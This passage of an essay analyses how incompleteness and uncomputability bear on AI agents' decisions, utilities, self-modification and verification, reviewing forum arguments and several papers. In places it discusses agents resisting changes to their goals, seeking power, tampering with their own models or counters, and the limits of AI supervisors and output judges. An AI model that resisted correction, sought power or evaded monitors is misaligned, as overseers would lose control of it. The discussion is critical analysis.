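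An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it gives every theorem of F probability 1 and obeys the usual laws, such as P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Since S is independent of F, a coherent assignment can give it any probability from 0 to 1. But Gödel's first theorem implies that no algorithm can compute a coherent assignment for all the sentences of arithmetic. If one could, we could go through the sentences in order and accept each one or its negation, always choosing one that has positive joint probability with everything accepted so far. This would produce a complete, consistent theory whose axioms a machine could recognise, which the theorem rules out.

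The 2013 system of Christiano and colleagues, which can describe its own probabilities, is coherent in this sense. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because such a definition would allow a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". Christiano and colleagues replaced the truth predicate with a symbol, P, for the system's own probabilities, which the system can describe accurately to within any margin of error, however small.

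Suppose a sentence L is true if and only if P(L), the probability the system gives L, is below 0.5. If P(L) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that and therefore of L, so P(L) would have to be 1. If P(L) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that L was false, so P(L) would have to be 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.5. The system is then certain that P(L) is very close to 0.5, but uncertain whether it is slightly below. This small doubt about its own probabilities prevents the contradiction that Tarski found.

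Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment exists, but their proof gives no method for calculating it. An agent facing the risky act would know that a suitable p exists but could not look it up.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction provides an algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences, but gives up full coherence on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market with a share for every sentence, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the agent's probability for the sentence that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences as the market runs.

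The traders in this market are programs that buy and sell based on the prices. Each must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit the market.

To set the prices for day n, the algorithm does the following:

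1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all of them, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list.
2. It looks for prices at which this large trader can gain at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Such prices exist because a trader's orders have to vary continuously with the prices.
3. It uses those prices as the day's probabilities.

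If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, and step 2 prevents this.

If a sentence S is independent, the theorem prover never proves S or its negation, so it never settles a bet on S. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that a market that paid out only on proofs would price provability rather than truth. Logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every "world" that agrees with the proofs so far, where a world marks every sentence true or false. Either S or its negation is true in each of these worlds, so the two prices should add up to about 1.

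Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of S settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0 because a trader with $1 could then spend 50 cents on S when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would get at least one share each time without ever spending more than $1 in total. As the price fell towards 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in any world where S is true. Such worlds always remain because nobody ever refutes S, so the trader would exploit the market.

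The agent can't tell from this guarantee which side of 0.4 the price will end up on. By a further theorem, the final price is at least C × 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest program that prints S. But the theorem specifies C only as some positive constant, so this minimum could be tiny.

The price of a true sentence may also stay below 1 forever. If F is consistent, the kiln whose controller searches for a contradiction in F burns forever. For every number n, F proves that the kiln is still burning at step n, so the price of each of these sentences goes to 1. The price of "the kiln burns forever" doesn't, because F can't prove that sentence. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that an agent's confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as it confirms more and more instances. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that no computable method can do this and also be coherent in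 the limit.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, how many days its price takes to rise permanently above a given level below 1, such as 0.9 or 0.99. With such a program, we could test any sentence by waiting the stated number of days for one level after another. If the price was still too low at some level, the sentence would have no proof. Running this test alongside a search for proofs would tell us whether any given sentence was provable, which no algorithm can do.

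The guarantees also don't cover a decision with a deadline. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23 and restored the algorithm's prices the next day, the whole sequence would still be a logical inductor. An agent that had to choose on day 23 would refuse the risky act no matter how good the evidence for S was.

Logical induction is therefore more useful as evidence that reasonable credences in unprovable sentences are possible than as a method for finding them. In practice, an agent may not need a precise credence. If its rough estimate of p is 0.9, the estimate can be off by 0.4 and the agent would still be right to take the risk.

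### Values that take too long to calculate

Chess programs have long chosen moves whose value is unknown. One forum commenter describes a program that values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, but can search only ten moves ahead. Early in the game, that search doesn't reach a win, draw or loss. The program therefore creates a second function, its advantage in pieces ten moves from now, and maximises that. It uses this strategy in order to win, but never calculates the expected utility of a move.

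The second function can be wrong. A program that counts pieces after the tenth move will give a low score to a queen sacrifice that wins on the twelfth. But every game ends in a result that the original utility function can score, so the program can check whether counting pieces helps it win. If the pottery agent used a stand-in for average cup capacity, it could never learn from experience whether the stand-in was right about worlds without cups.

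An agent that is considering an upgrade has a harder version of this problem, because it can't use its present computer to work out everything it would do with a faster one. Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes that it learn from its own record instead. At time t, the agent looks back at each earlier action, taken at time i, and calculates what followed:

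[ u(i) + γ·u(i+1) + … + γ^(t−i)·u(t) ] ÷ ( 1 − γ^(t−i+1) )

Here u(i) is the utility of the history up to time i, and γ is the discount factor. The division makes short and long records comparable, because an action followed by a constant utility gets the same score however long ago it happened. The agent treats these scores as extra observations and learns a model that predicts them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted score, without simulating its future decisions.

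For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets utilities of 0.5 and 0.5 after an ordinary action. The score is (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 0.19 = 5. After adding memory, the agent gets 0.4 while it installs the memory, then 0.7 and 0.7. The score is (0.4 + 0.63 + 0.567) ÷ 0.271, or about 5.9. If this keeps happening, the agent will learn that more memory is worth having, even though it couldn't have calculated in advance how it would use the memory. Hibbard compares this to research on chess programs, which found a relationship between search depth and playing strength. That relationship can be used to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it.

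This method needs a record of similar changes. It should work well for the tenth memory upgrade, but it offers little help with the first rewrite of an agent's goals. It also needs u to score everything that has happened, which the pottery agent's U0 can't always do.

Hibbard also suggests that agents could avoid incompleteness altogether. According to current physics, the universe can hold no more than about 10^120 bits of information, so an agent could limit its reasoning to finite collections up to some fixed size, using a theory that is consistent, complete and decidable. Values that were unprovable would instead be infeasible to compute. The agent could settle any question by checking every case, but 10^120 bits have 2^(10^120) possible arrangements. It also couldn't express a goal that depends on all whole numbers, such as owning a ticket that pays if Goodstein's theorem is true. Hibbard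 thinks inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents.

### Preferences without a score for every world

The orthodox view in decision theory also gives a philosophical reason to doubt that an agent has to calculate utilities before it can choose. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, by Easwaran, describes this view, held by Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, on which preferences are fundamental. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a theorem shows that probabilities and utilities can represent them, but the agent doesn't have to consult these numbers. Easwaran argues for an alternative. The orthodox view is also of limited use to someone building an agent, who has to give it some procedure that produces the preferences.

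In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against the assumption that a rational agent has a computable function that takes a complete description of the physical world and returns its utility. This assumption excludes some goals that are easy to state. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A complete history of the world could be an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that scores these histories can look for the 1, but if the agent never presses the button, the program will search forever. No program can calculate the value of every history, even though every history has one.

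Demski proposes instead giving values to events, such as "I press the button this week", using a framework that Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker. An event doesn't have to describe the whole world, and the framework doesn't assume that complete descriptions exist. The values do have to be consistent, so if A and B can't both happen, the value of "A or B" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities.

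In the button example, suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that it will never press the button. It assigns probability 0.45 to pressing it on the first day, 0.225 to the second day, and half as much to each later day. Its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button has fallen to about 0.53, and the expected value is about 0.6. After four days, the expected value is −2.8. Pressing the button immediately is worth 10, so the agent presses it on the first day. These calculations need only simple arithmetic, although no algorithm can compute the underlying function on whole histories.

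Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, in which the agent can revise its expectations freely as long as no efficient trader can exploit them. He acknowledges that if waiting has some benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it. Logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether a process will ever stop, so this mistaken belief can be coherent.

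In her review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy agreed that ontological crises are a real problem. But she thought that assigning values to events only hinted at a solution, since Demski doesn't say what language describes the events or how observations should change their values. She also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions, and questioned how often their expectations would be easier to compute. Another commenter expected that a working program for updating event values would look much like one with a utility function. These are good objections to the proposal as a design for an agent, but the button example still shows that an agent can have sensible preferences between its options when it has no way to score every possible history.

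### The argument's extra premise

The argument from Gödel concludes that an agent can't assess some modifications because it can't prove certain values. This requires an extra premise, that an agent may act only on what it can prove. The Gödel machine and the agents that face the Löbian obstacle are restricted in this way, but an agent that maximises expected utility isn't. For that agent, the argument shows only that some assessments will remain uncertain however long it thinks.

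Incompleteness still affects how good those assessments are. Because of it, no algorithm can give the agent coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic, and an agent that learns only from proofs in F may never become certain of some truths. Such an agent may therefore choose the safe act when the risky one would have yielded 10.

### When there is no value to estimate

Probabilities don't help in the same way when U0 assigns no value, because the agent has no correct value to estimate. The earlier table scores a at 3 and b at 5 but has no entry for c. The agent can refute any claim that U0 gives c a particular value, so the probability a logical inductor assigns to each such claim would go to 0.

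Someone therefore has to add a rule. If the agent is choosing between b and c, four possible rules lead to these results:

| Rule | What someone has to add to U0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | A score for every unlisted state, such as 0 | b |
| Incomplete preferences | Permission to leave c unranked | Either |
| Worst case | A list of possible scores, such as 9 and −9 | b |
| Probabilities over extensions | The same list, with a probability q for 9 | c if q is above 7/9 |

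Recent work on AIXI includes both default values and worst cases. AIXI's hypotheses about the world include programs that predict the agent's observations for a while and then stop. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs. A utility function defined only on infinite histories therefore gives no value to some histories the agent considers possible.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two ways to handle a history that breaks off. One treats the break as the agent's death and gives the unfinished history its own utility, such as the total reward so far. The other treats the break as a gap in the agent's knowledge and assumes the worst possible continuation.

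In one example, the agent chooses between two actions at every step, and the reward at step t is weighted by 1/2^t. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Always choosing the first action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, with no further reward, always choosing the second is worth only 2/3, so the first is better. The worst-case rule instead assumes that after a history ends, the agent keeps receiving the lowest reward available, which is 1 at every step. Always choosing the second action is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk even though the worst-case rule sounds more cautious.

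Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these breaks usually correspond to death, and they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The theory of computation explains why the agent can't remove the unfinished histories, but it doesn't determine whether the second action is worth 2/3 or 4/3.

An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to make up a score. It prefers b to a and doesn't rank c against either. But this can lead it to trade down. Suppose it has b and someone offers it c in exchange. It may accept, since it doesn't rank c below b. If someone then offers it a for c, it may accept again, and it ends up with a when it could have kept b. The agent can prevent this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse, but that is another rule that wasn't in U0.

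Leaving c unranked can also affect choices that seem to have little to do with c. Suppose an action leads to b with probability 0.999 and to c with probability 0.001. If c could have any score, the agent can't tell whether the action is better than getting a for certain. If it knows that every acceptable score for c lies between −9 and 9, the action's expected score is between 4.986 and 5.004, so it is better than a. A range is often enough to make a decision, but someone has to justify it.

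The last rule in the table treats the agent as uncertain about how to extend U0. If it gives a probability of q to the extension with 9 and 1 − q to the one with −9, the expected value of c is

9q − 9(1 − q) = 18q − 9

This exceeds 5 when q is above 7/9, or about 0.78. Both extensions agree about a and b, so their scores are on the same scale and it is reasonable to average them.

The calculation has the same form as the one for the risky act, but p and q are different kinds of number. The probability p is the agent's credence in S, which is either true or false, so a high p is a mistake if S is false. No fact about U0 makes either extension correct, so q can be an estimate only if the goal refers to something outside the table, such as what the agent's owner would say about c. Otherwise, choosing q is another way of deciding how much to value c.

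### When every outcome has a value but the average does not

De Blanc's 2009 theorem concerns an agent whose utility function scores every infinite sequence of observations. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, and each of these probabilities must have a computable lower limit, such as 2^(−i) for an environment that program number i describes. The utility function must also be unbounded in such a way that, for any target, a program can find a finite string of observations that guarantees at least that much utility. Any computable function without an upper limit meets this last condition.

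The proof shows that extremely valuable environments are too probable for the expected utility to be finite:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. For any computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n.
2. For each program that prints a number, there is an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then shows it observations worth at least that number. It shows the same observations whatever the agent does.
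3. These environments may be very improbable, but their probabilities can't shrink faster than some computable function allows.
4. B outgrows that function infinitely often. For infinitely many environments, utility times probability is therefore at least 1.
5. The positive part of the expected utility has no finite sum, so the expected utility of any policy is either infinite or undefined.

If the utility function is also unbounded below in the same way, the same argument shows that the negative part of the expected utility is infinite too. The expected utility of every policy is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

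Computability matters in step 4, where the utilities grow faster than any computable function while the probabilities shrink at a limited rate. De Blanc gives an example that the theorem doesn't cover, in which the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Utility then has no upper limit, but the expected utility of every policy is finite. This function is uncomputable, so a program can't reliably find sequences that score above a given target. For computable functions, his earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), concludes that expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

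The theorem doesn't rely on incompleteness. B is uncomputable for much the same reason that the halting problem is unsolvable, and the proof uses a program that refers to itself, as Gödel's construction uses a sentence that refers to itself. But the theorem doesn't depend on which axioms the agent has or on any sentence those axioms can't prove or disprove. The agent could even prove that its own expected utilities are undefined.

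A similar problem can arise without such a wide range of hypotheses. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a population of AI programs that design their successors. If a program's utility is the logarithm of its fitness, utility falls without limit as fitness approaches 0 and is undefined at 0. A persistent share of very unfit programs can therefore make the average utility extremely negative or undefined. If average utility is instead a bounded, continuous function of fitness, it converges whenever fitness does.

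De Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy, but it can change the agent's choices. Suppose an agent that valued n cups at n now values them at n ÷ (n + 1,000), which is always below 1. It still prefers more cups to fewer. Under the original function, a half chance of 9,000 cups has an expected utility of 4,500, so the agent prefers it to 1,000 cups for certain. Under the bounded function, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the certain cups have a utility of 0.5, so the agent refuses the gamble.

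Even when a bounded utility function scores every history, there may be no best choice. In another example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent gets 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button on day t, and 0 if it never does. Pressing on day 10 is worth 0.9, pressing on day 100 is worth 0.99, and waiting one more day is always better. An agent that insists on the best option will never press the button, while one that accepts anything within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1 can press it on day 100. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value.

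## New versions of the claim and the replies, 2023 to 2026

Infinite utility also plays a part in a recent argument that Gödel's theorems make AI alignment impossible. Alignment here means giving an AI goals that its designers want and that it will keep. Donatas Lučiūnas, who was posting about AI goals on LessWrong by March 2023, makes the argument in *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*. It has four steps:

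1. If an outcome has infinite utility, actions that might lead to it beat every action with a finite value, however small the chance. Lučiūnas takes this from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward.
2. Gödel's theorems and Fitch's paradox show that some truths may be unknowable.
3. "An outcome with infinite utility exists" may be one of them, so its probability is above zero.
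4. Any agent that notices this will pursue the infinite outcome instead of its designers' goal.

Fitch's paradox, named after the American logician Frederic Fitch, concerns truths that nobody happens to know. Suppose a sealed crate holds 12 cups and nobody knows it. Then nobody can come to know that "the crate holds 12 cups and nobody knows it" is true, because learning the first half would make the second half false.

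Neither Fitch's paradox nor Gödel's theorem shows that the sentence about infinite utility is unknowable. An agent with a bounded utility function, such as the one that values n cups at n ÷ (n + 1,000), can easily refute it by reading that function. If the sentence were independent of the agent's axioms, a probability above zero would be reasonable, as it is for other independent sentences. But Lučiūnas would first have to say whose utility he means and then show that the agent's axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence.

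Forum posts aren't peer reviewed, but several commenters examined this one. One objected that "outcome with infinite utility" might be nonsense rather than true, false or unknowable, and that an undefined phrase has no probability. Another compared it to dividing by zero. Lučiūnas asked for a proof that the phrase was nonsense, and said that without one its probability must be above zero. This reverses the burden of proof, because the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the phrase has a meaning.

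A third commenter pointed out that the arithmetic fails even if infinite utilities make sense. If an action has a 99% chance of infinite positive utility and a 0.001% chance of infinite negative utility, its expected utility is undefined. Even without the negative outcome, almost any action has some tiny chance of leading to the infinite reward, so making cups and seizing power would both have infinite expected utility, and neither would be better. Lučiūnas answered that this failure doesn't show that the outcome is impossible. That's true, but his first step uses the same arithmetic to conclude that one kind of action is better.

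Lučiūnas comes closer to the pottery agent's problem in a related argument that appeals to Fitch rather than Gödel. He imagines an agent that has the goal its designers gave it, but there may also be a "fundamental" goal that it ought to follow. If this goal exists, the agent does better by looking for it. If it doesn't, Lučiūnas leaves the value of each option blank, because there would be no scale to measure it on. He concludes that the agent should search, and that it may never be able to stop because the fundamental goal could be unknowable.

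Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.01 to the fundamental goal existing, and searching for it would be worth 100 if it does. The expected value of searching is 0.01 × 100 plus 0.99 times a blank, which is also a blank. As one commenter noted, the expected value of the other option is blank too, so the table favours neither. It is also unclear why there would be no scale, since the agent still has the utility function its designers gave it. Another commenter described an agent whose goal is to maximise whatever function is written in a letter on Mount Everest. That agent has a good reason to go and look, but only because its present goal refers to the letter.

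### Which goal should judge the factory?

In *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, Lučiūnas moves from an unknown future goal to a known one. His cup-making agent will want paperclips from New Year's Eve, and its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. He argues that an intelligent agent would start it immediately because it knows what it will want later. This argument doesn't use incompleteness, but it challenges the rule that an agent judges every change by its current utility function.

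If starting the factory has no effect on cups, an agent that cares only about cups is indifferent, and it might start the factory or not. The disagreement matters more if the factory has a cost. Suppose the agent can spend December making 100 cups and then make 400 paperclips in January, or it can spend December building the factory and then make 1,000 paperclips. Different goals then lead to different choices:

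| What the agent wants in December | Make cups | Build the factory | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups only | 100 | 0 | Make cups |
| December's cups plus January's paperclips | 500 | 1,000 | Build the factory |
| Whatever it will want in January | 400 | 1,000 | Build the factory |

The commenter who read the change as one fixed goal had the second row in mind. He compared it to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue afterwards. A machine following the order would get the blue paint ready in time, and its goal would not change at New Year. Another commenter suggested that the agent might see itself as two agents, the first of which dies at the end of the year. The first would then give up the second's ability to make paperclips if that produced more cups.

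These replies show that Lučiūnas hasn't described the agent fully. He says it will want paperclips in January, but not whether it cares about January's paperclips now. He thinks the agent is unintelligent if it ignores the coming change and disloyal to its goal if it prepares for it. But an agent can take the change into account and still judge everything by its current goal of making cups. It might hide a stock of clay or try to prevent the change, like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues.

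Lučiūnas was right on one point, that an agent could resist a change of goal even if its goal included no clause against being changed. A commenter had said such a clause was necessary, and Lučiūnas replied that goal preservation is supposed to be a common means to other ends, as Omohundro had argued in 2008.

Gerardus Mercator, another LessWrong user, discussed a harder case with Lučiūnas. In a year, a paperclip maker's goal will reverse and it will want as few paperclips as possible. It must now make an irreversible decision that will take two years to carry out. Lučiūnas thought it should use the utility function it will have when the outcome arrives. Mercator expected it to follow its present goal, and perhaps to destroy itself after 0.99 years or build a successor that would keep making paperclips.

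Lučiūnas then described a new paperclip maker that knows very little. Its current utility function gives no value to paperclip factories, so it might destroy some before it learns what they are for. He thought the agent should be careful because a function it acquires later might value them. Mercator replied that the agent can only predict its future function, not consult it, and that if it predicted it would come to value factories, it would start valuing them now. Its best prediction would therefore average out to its current view. He also distinguished ends from means, arguing that learning that factories make paperclips changes the agent's estimate of which plans work, but its utility function still counts paperclips.

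The first of these replies works for estimates. If an agent expects to raise its estimate of a factory's usefulness tomorrow, it should raise it today. But the reply doesn't work for a change that someone imposes on the agent's goal. The cup maker knows exactly what its January function will be, but that gives it no reason to value paperclips in December.

The second reply is stronger because it explains the case for caution without appealing to a future utility function. Suppose an unfamiliar building has a 50% chance of being a factory that will make 1,000 paperclips, and the agent could instead melt it down to make 200. Leaving it alone has an expected value of 500 paperclips. If the agent can give up 10 paperclips to find out what the building is for, and then choose the better option, it expects 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 200 − 10 = 590, so learning first is already the best choice under its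 current utility function.

### Preparing for every possible goal

Lučiūnas replied to the point about prediction that the agent doesn't have to know its future function. He appealed to robust decision making, a method for choosing plans that work reasonably well across many possible futures. He illustrated it with a story in which a Christian, a Muslim, a humanist and others disagree about which of five options is best, until someone suggests taking the one that leaves the most freedom to change the decision later. Lučiūnas thinks that for an AI that doesn't know its future goals, this means seeking power.

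The method needs a measure of how well a plan does in each future. When only the state of the world is uncertain, the agent's current utility function provides one. When the goal may change, the agent has to decide whether a future counts as a success if the agent gets what it wants by then. Lučiūnas and his critics disagree about this.

For example, suppose the pottery agent can make 100 cups now or store materials that it could later turn into 60 cups or 60 paperclips. Let q be the probability that its goal changes to paperclips before it uses the materials. Under its current function, making cups is worth 100 and storing materials is worth 60 × (1 − q), so making cups is always better. Under the function it will have later, making cups is worth 100 × (1 − q) and storing materials is worth 60, so storing is better if q is above 0.4. If the agent instead considers the worst case under the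 later function, making cups is worth 0 and storing materials is worth 60, so it stores them.

Storing materials can therefore be the robust choice, but only for an agent that already cares about satisfying its later goals. Even then, the materials are valuable only because the agent eventually uses them. Mercator made a similar point with a utility function that adds up the number of paperclips that exist over all future time. An agent that spends all its effort on survival never makes a paperclip, so it scores 0. If it makes one as soon as it can and then concentrates on survival, it scores the chance of success times the paperclip's expected lifetime, which is 90 paperclip-years for a 90% chance and a lifetime of 100 years. The agent may still want a lot of power, but not as a replacement for its goal.

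Another argument on LessWrong starts from self-reference. A powerful AI that tries to improve the physical world is part of that world, so its model of the world has to include itself. According to the argument, such an AI would corrupt its model to make its goal look satisfied unless the goal included keeping the model accurate, so not every goal is compatible with every level of intelligence. Commenters replied that accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants real paperclips and uses its current, accurate model to evaluate corrupting that model will predict very few paperclips and reject the plan. An agent whose goal refers to a counting machine's display might well tamper with the machine, but that goal never referred to real paperclips, and incompleteness plays no part in either case.

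### Will the next version still be safe?

In 2026, *PNAS Nexus* published *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem*, in which Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will show undecidable behaviour, and infer that powerful AI models will be unpredictable. But an undecidability result rules out only a method that answers every question of some kind. If a pottery's computer can run any program a customer supplies, nobody can predict everything it will do, but a separate timer can still guarantee that the kiln switches off at six.

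Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. The paper is a preprint from June 2026 that names no journal. It uses three main definitions:

- A safety property, P, is a set of functions. A program has the property if the function it computes belongs to the set, so only its behaviour matters.
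- A transition operator, Φ, is a procedure that always finishes and turns the text of any program into the text of its next version. If two programs behave alike, their next versions must behave alike too.
- Φ disrupts P if at least one program that has P loses it in the rewrite. A program that never gives any output must also lack P, both before and after the rewrite.

Gumbau Mezquita keeps P, the standard of safety, fixed while the program changes. He argues that if P changed to match whatever the system did, everything would count as safe. A similar reason applies to judging a rewrite by the current utility function.

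His theorem is that, if Φ disrupts P, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary program whether the rewrite leaves its status unchanged, meaning that the program has P both before and after or lacks it both times. Rice's theorem applies because this depends only on the program's behaviour and is true of some programs but not others. The proof is correct, but like Rice's theorem it rules out only a method that works for all programs. He draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can predict whether the next version will have P even when we know that the present version does.

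His own example contradicts this. P is the property of answering every question, and Φ produces a version that answers only the first, so no next version has P. If we know that the present version has P, we can always predict correctly that the rewrite will destroy it. The theorem still holds in this case because, without that knowledge, we would have to work out whether an arbitrary program answers every question.

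The stronger conclusion is true for some other rewrites. Suppose the next version answers question n only if the old version answers 0 to every question up to and including n, and otherwise runs forever. Take an old version that answers question n with 1 if a given program e has stopped within n steps, and with 0 if it hasn't. We know this old version answers every question, but its next version does so if and only if e never stops. A method that could always predict whether the next version answers every question would therefore solve the halting problem.

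Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the system's behaviour stops changing. A counterexample shows that this doesn't follow. Let Φ add 1 to all of a program's answers, unless its first answer is 0, in which case the next version never answers anything. This rewrite disrupts P. But if we start with a program that always answers 1, the next version always answers 2, the one after that always answers 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, and a short proof by induction shows that every version answers every question. The counterexample applies even if a program that only counts upwards isn't a general intelligence, because his proof doesn't use any assumption about generality.

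His argument about testing is stronger. Suppose an inspector at stage t asks questions 0 to t and approves the current version of a program if every answer is safe. The version at stage t can give safe answers up to question t and unsafe answers to every later question, so each version passes inspection even though it is unsafe. This works against any inspector who checks only finitely many answers at each stage and whose choice of questions a program can predict.

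He claims that any inspection that finishes must have this weakness, but an inspector can also read the program. If the program's text is "answer 1 to everything", the inspector knows its answers to infinitely many questions without asking any. For the same reason, his argument that one AI can't reliably supervise another is incomplete. He says a supervisor must either be weaker than the system it checks, and so miss some violations, or be just as hard to certify. But checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a simple supervisor could check a safety proof written by a far more capable system. That system would then share the Gödel machine's limitation and have to give up any safe action or rewrite that it couldn't prove safe.

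### Building programs that have the property

Two years earlier, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) had also started from Rice's theorem but reached a more hopeful conclusion, in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. *Scientific Reports* published the paper in May 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But designers can start with components that provably have the property they want and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This can produce infinitely many different programs, each with a proof that it has the property.

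Their simplest example uses a judge, a program that takes an input and a proposed output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The designer puts the judge between the AI and the world, and the system replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge is known to accept. For instance, a pottery AI could propose a temperature for each firing. The judge would reject anything above 1,300 degrees, and the default would be to leave the kiln off. No output above 1,300 degrees could then get through, however often the AI rewrote the program that proposes temperatures, provided it didn't change the judge or the default.

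This works only if the AI always finishes its calculation, since the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. A neural network that applies a fixed number of layers always finishes. But Melo and colleagues point out that running the network in a loop can remove this guarantee, as in an AI agent that keeps acting until it decides its task is done. They suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also consider a utility function that penalizes running too long by more than any reward the agent could earn.

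Gumbau Mezquita replies that requiring programs to halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list exactly the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. An engineer could in principle check one finite machine by going through all its states, but no algorithm could decide every safety claim about all possible finite machines. Checking even one machine may take too long. He compares it to chess, which by his figure has about 10^44 positions, far too many to examine.

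Trakhtenbrot's theorem is also about arbitrary sentences. "Everything is identical to itself" is true in every finite structure, and the proof takes one line. A similarly short proof covers the temperature filter, whatever program is behind it. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if designers limit the rewrites a system can make, but says the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. Melo and colleagues accept that their default outputs may make a system less useful. How much a system would lose depends on its purpose, and neither computability theorem measures the loss.

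Writing the judge is the hardest part of this approach. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already turned human preferences into a program that returns "true" or "false" for every input and output. If the pottery agent's judge approved only states where cups hold more than 0.3 litres on average, it would have no answer for a state without cups until somebody added a rule, as with U0.

### Successors that settle old questions

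In *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) suggest that incompleteness could keep an AI developing. The paper is an October preprint with no journal listed, and most of the authors work at the company GaiaLogic. They use Gödel's theorems only as a guide to design in the introduction, but in the formal part they assume that the agent's reasoning meets the theorems' conditions exactly.

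Their agent moves through a series of formal systems, F0, F1, F2 and so on, each of which meets those conditions. At any stage, the agent may have a verdict only on sentences that its current system can prove or refute. Each sentence without a verdict is either one that the agent could settle with more work or one that is independent of its current system.

Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem implies that the second group is never empty. The agent can settle any of these sentences only by moving to a successor system. The successor must be able to describe its predecessor's sentences and proofs, and it must meet the same conditions as its predecessor, so it has independent sentences of its own. This result, which Hegelich and colleagues call successor incompleteness, follows directly from Gödel's theorem.

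They also propose a way to find successors. Suppose the pottery agent reasons in F and wants to know whether both of its kilns will burn forever. A proof search breaks this into one question about each kiln, then runs out of time. The first kiln's controller is a simple loop, and F can prove that it never stops, but the search hasn't got that far. The second controller is the one that searches for a contradiction in F, so F, if it is sound, can't settle whether it ever stops. The agent could try adding any of four axioms:

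| New axiom | Result |
|---|---|
| The first kiln burns forever | Adds nothing, because F already proves it |
| The first kiln stops | Produces a contradiction |
| The second kiln burns forever | Consistent, and settles the second question |
| The second kiln stops | Also consistent, and settles the question the other way |

Hegelich and colleagues prove that if the original question is independent of the system, at least one of the smaller questions must be too, since otherwise their answers would settle the original. The agent has no general way to tell which smaller questions are independent, so Hegelich and colleagues want it to explore several candidates in parallel and discard those that turn out to be inconsistent.

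The last two rows both count as successful extensions. But if F is consistent, the second kiln burns forever, so the successor in the last row gives the wrong answer. Discarding inconsistent candidates won't remove that successor. Hegelich and colleagues leave the choice to a further selection step, which they describe as a commitment that doesn't rest on deduction. They accept that a new system may introduce new errors.

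They contrast this agent with the Gödel machine, which gets nothing from an unfinished proof search, whereas their agent would use the search to generate new axioms. They also argue that the Gödel machine's original axioms and the number of steps searched determine each of its successors, but the successors also depend on what the machine observes. Two machines with the same axioms can receive different inputs, prove different things about their surroundings and become quite different programs.

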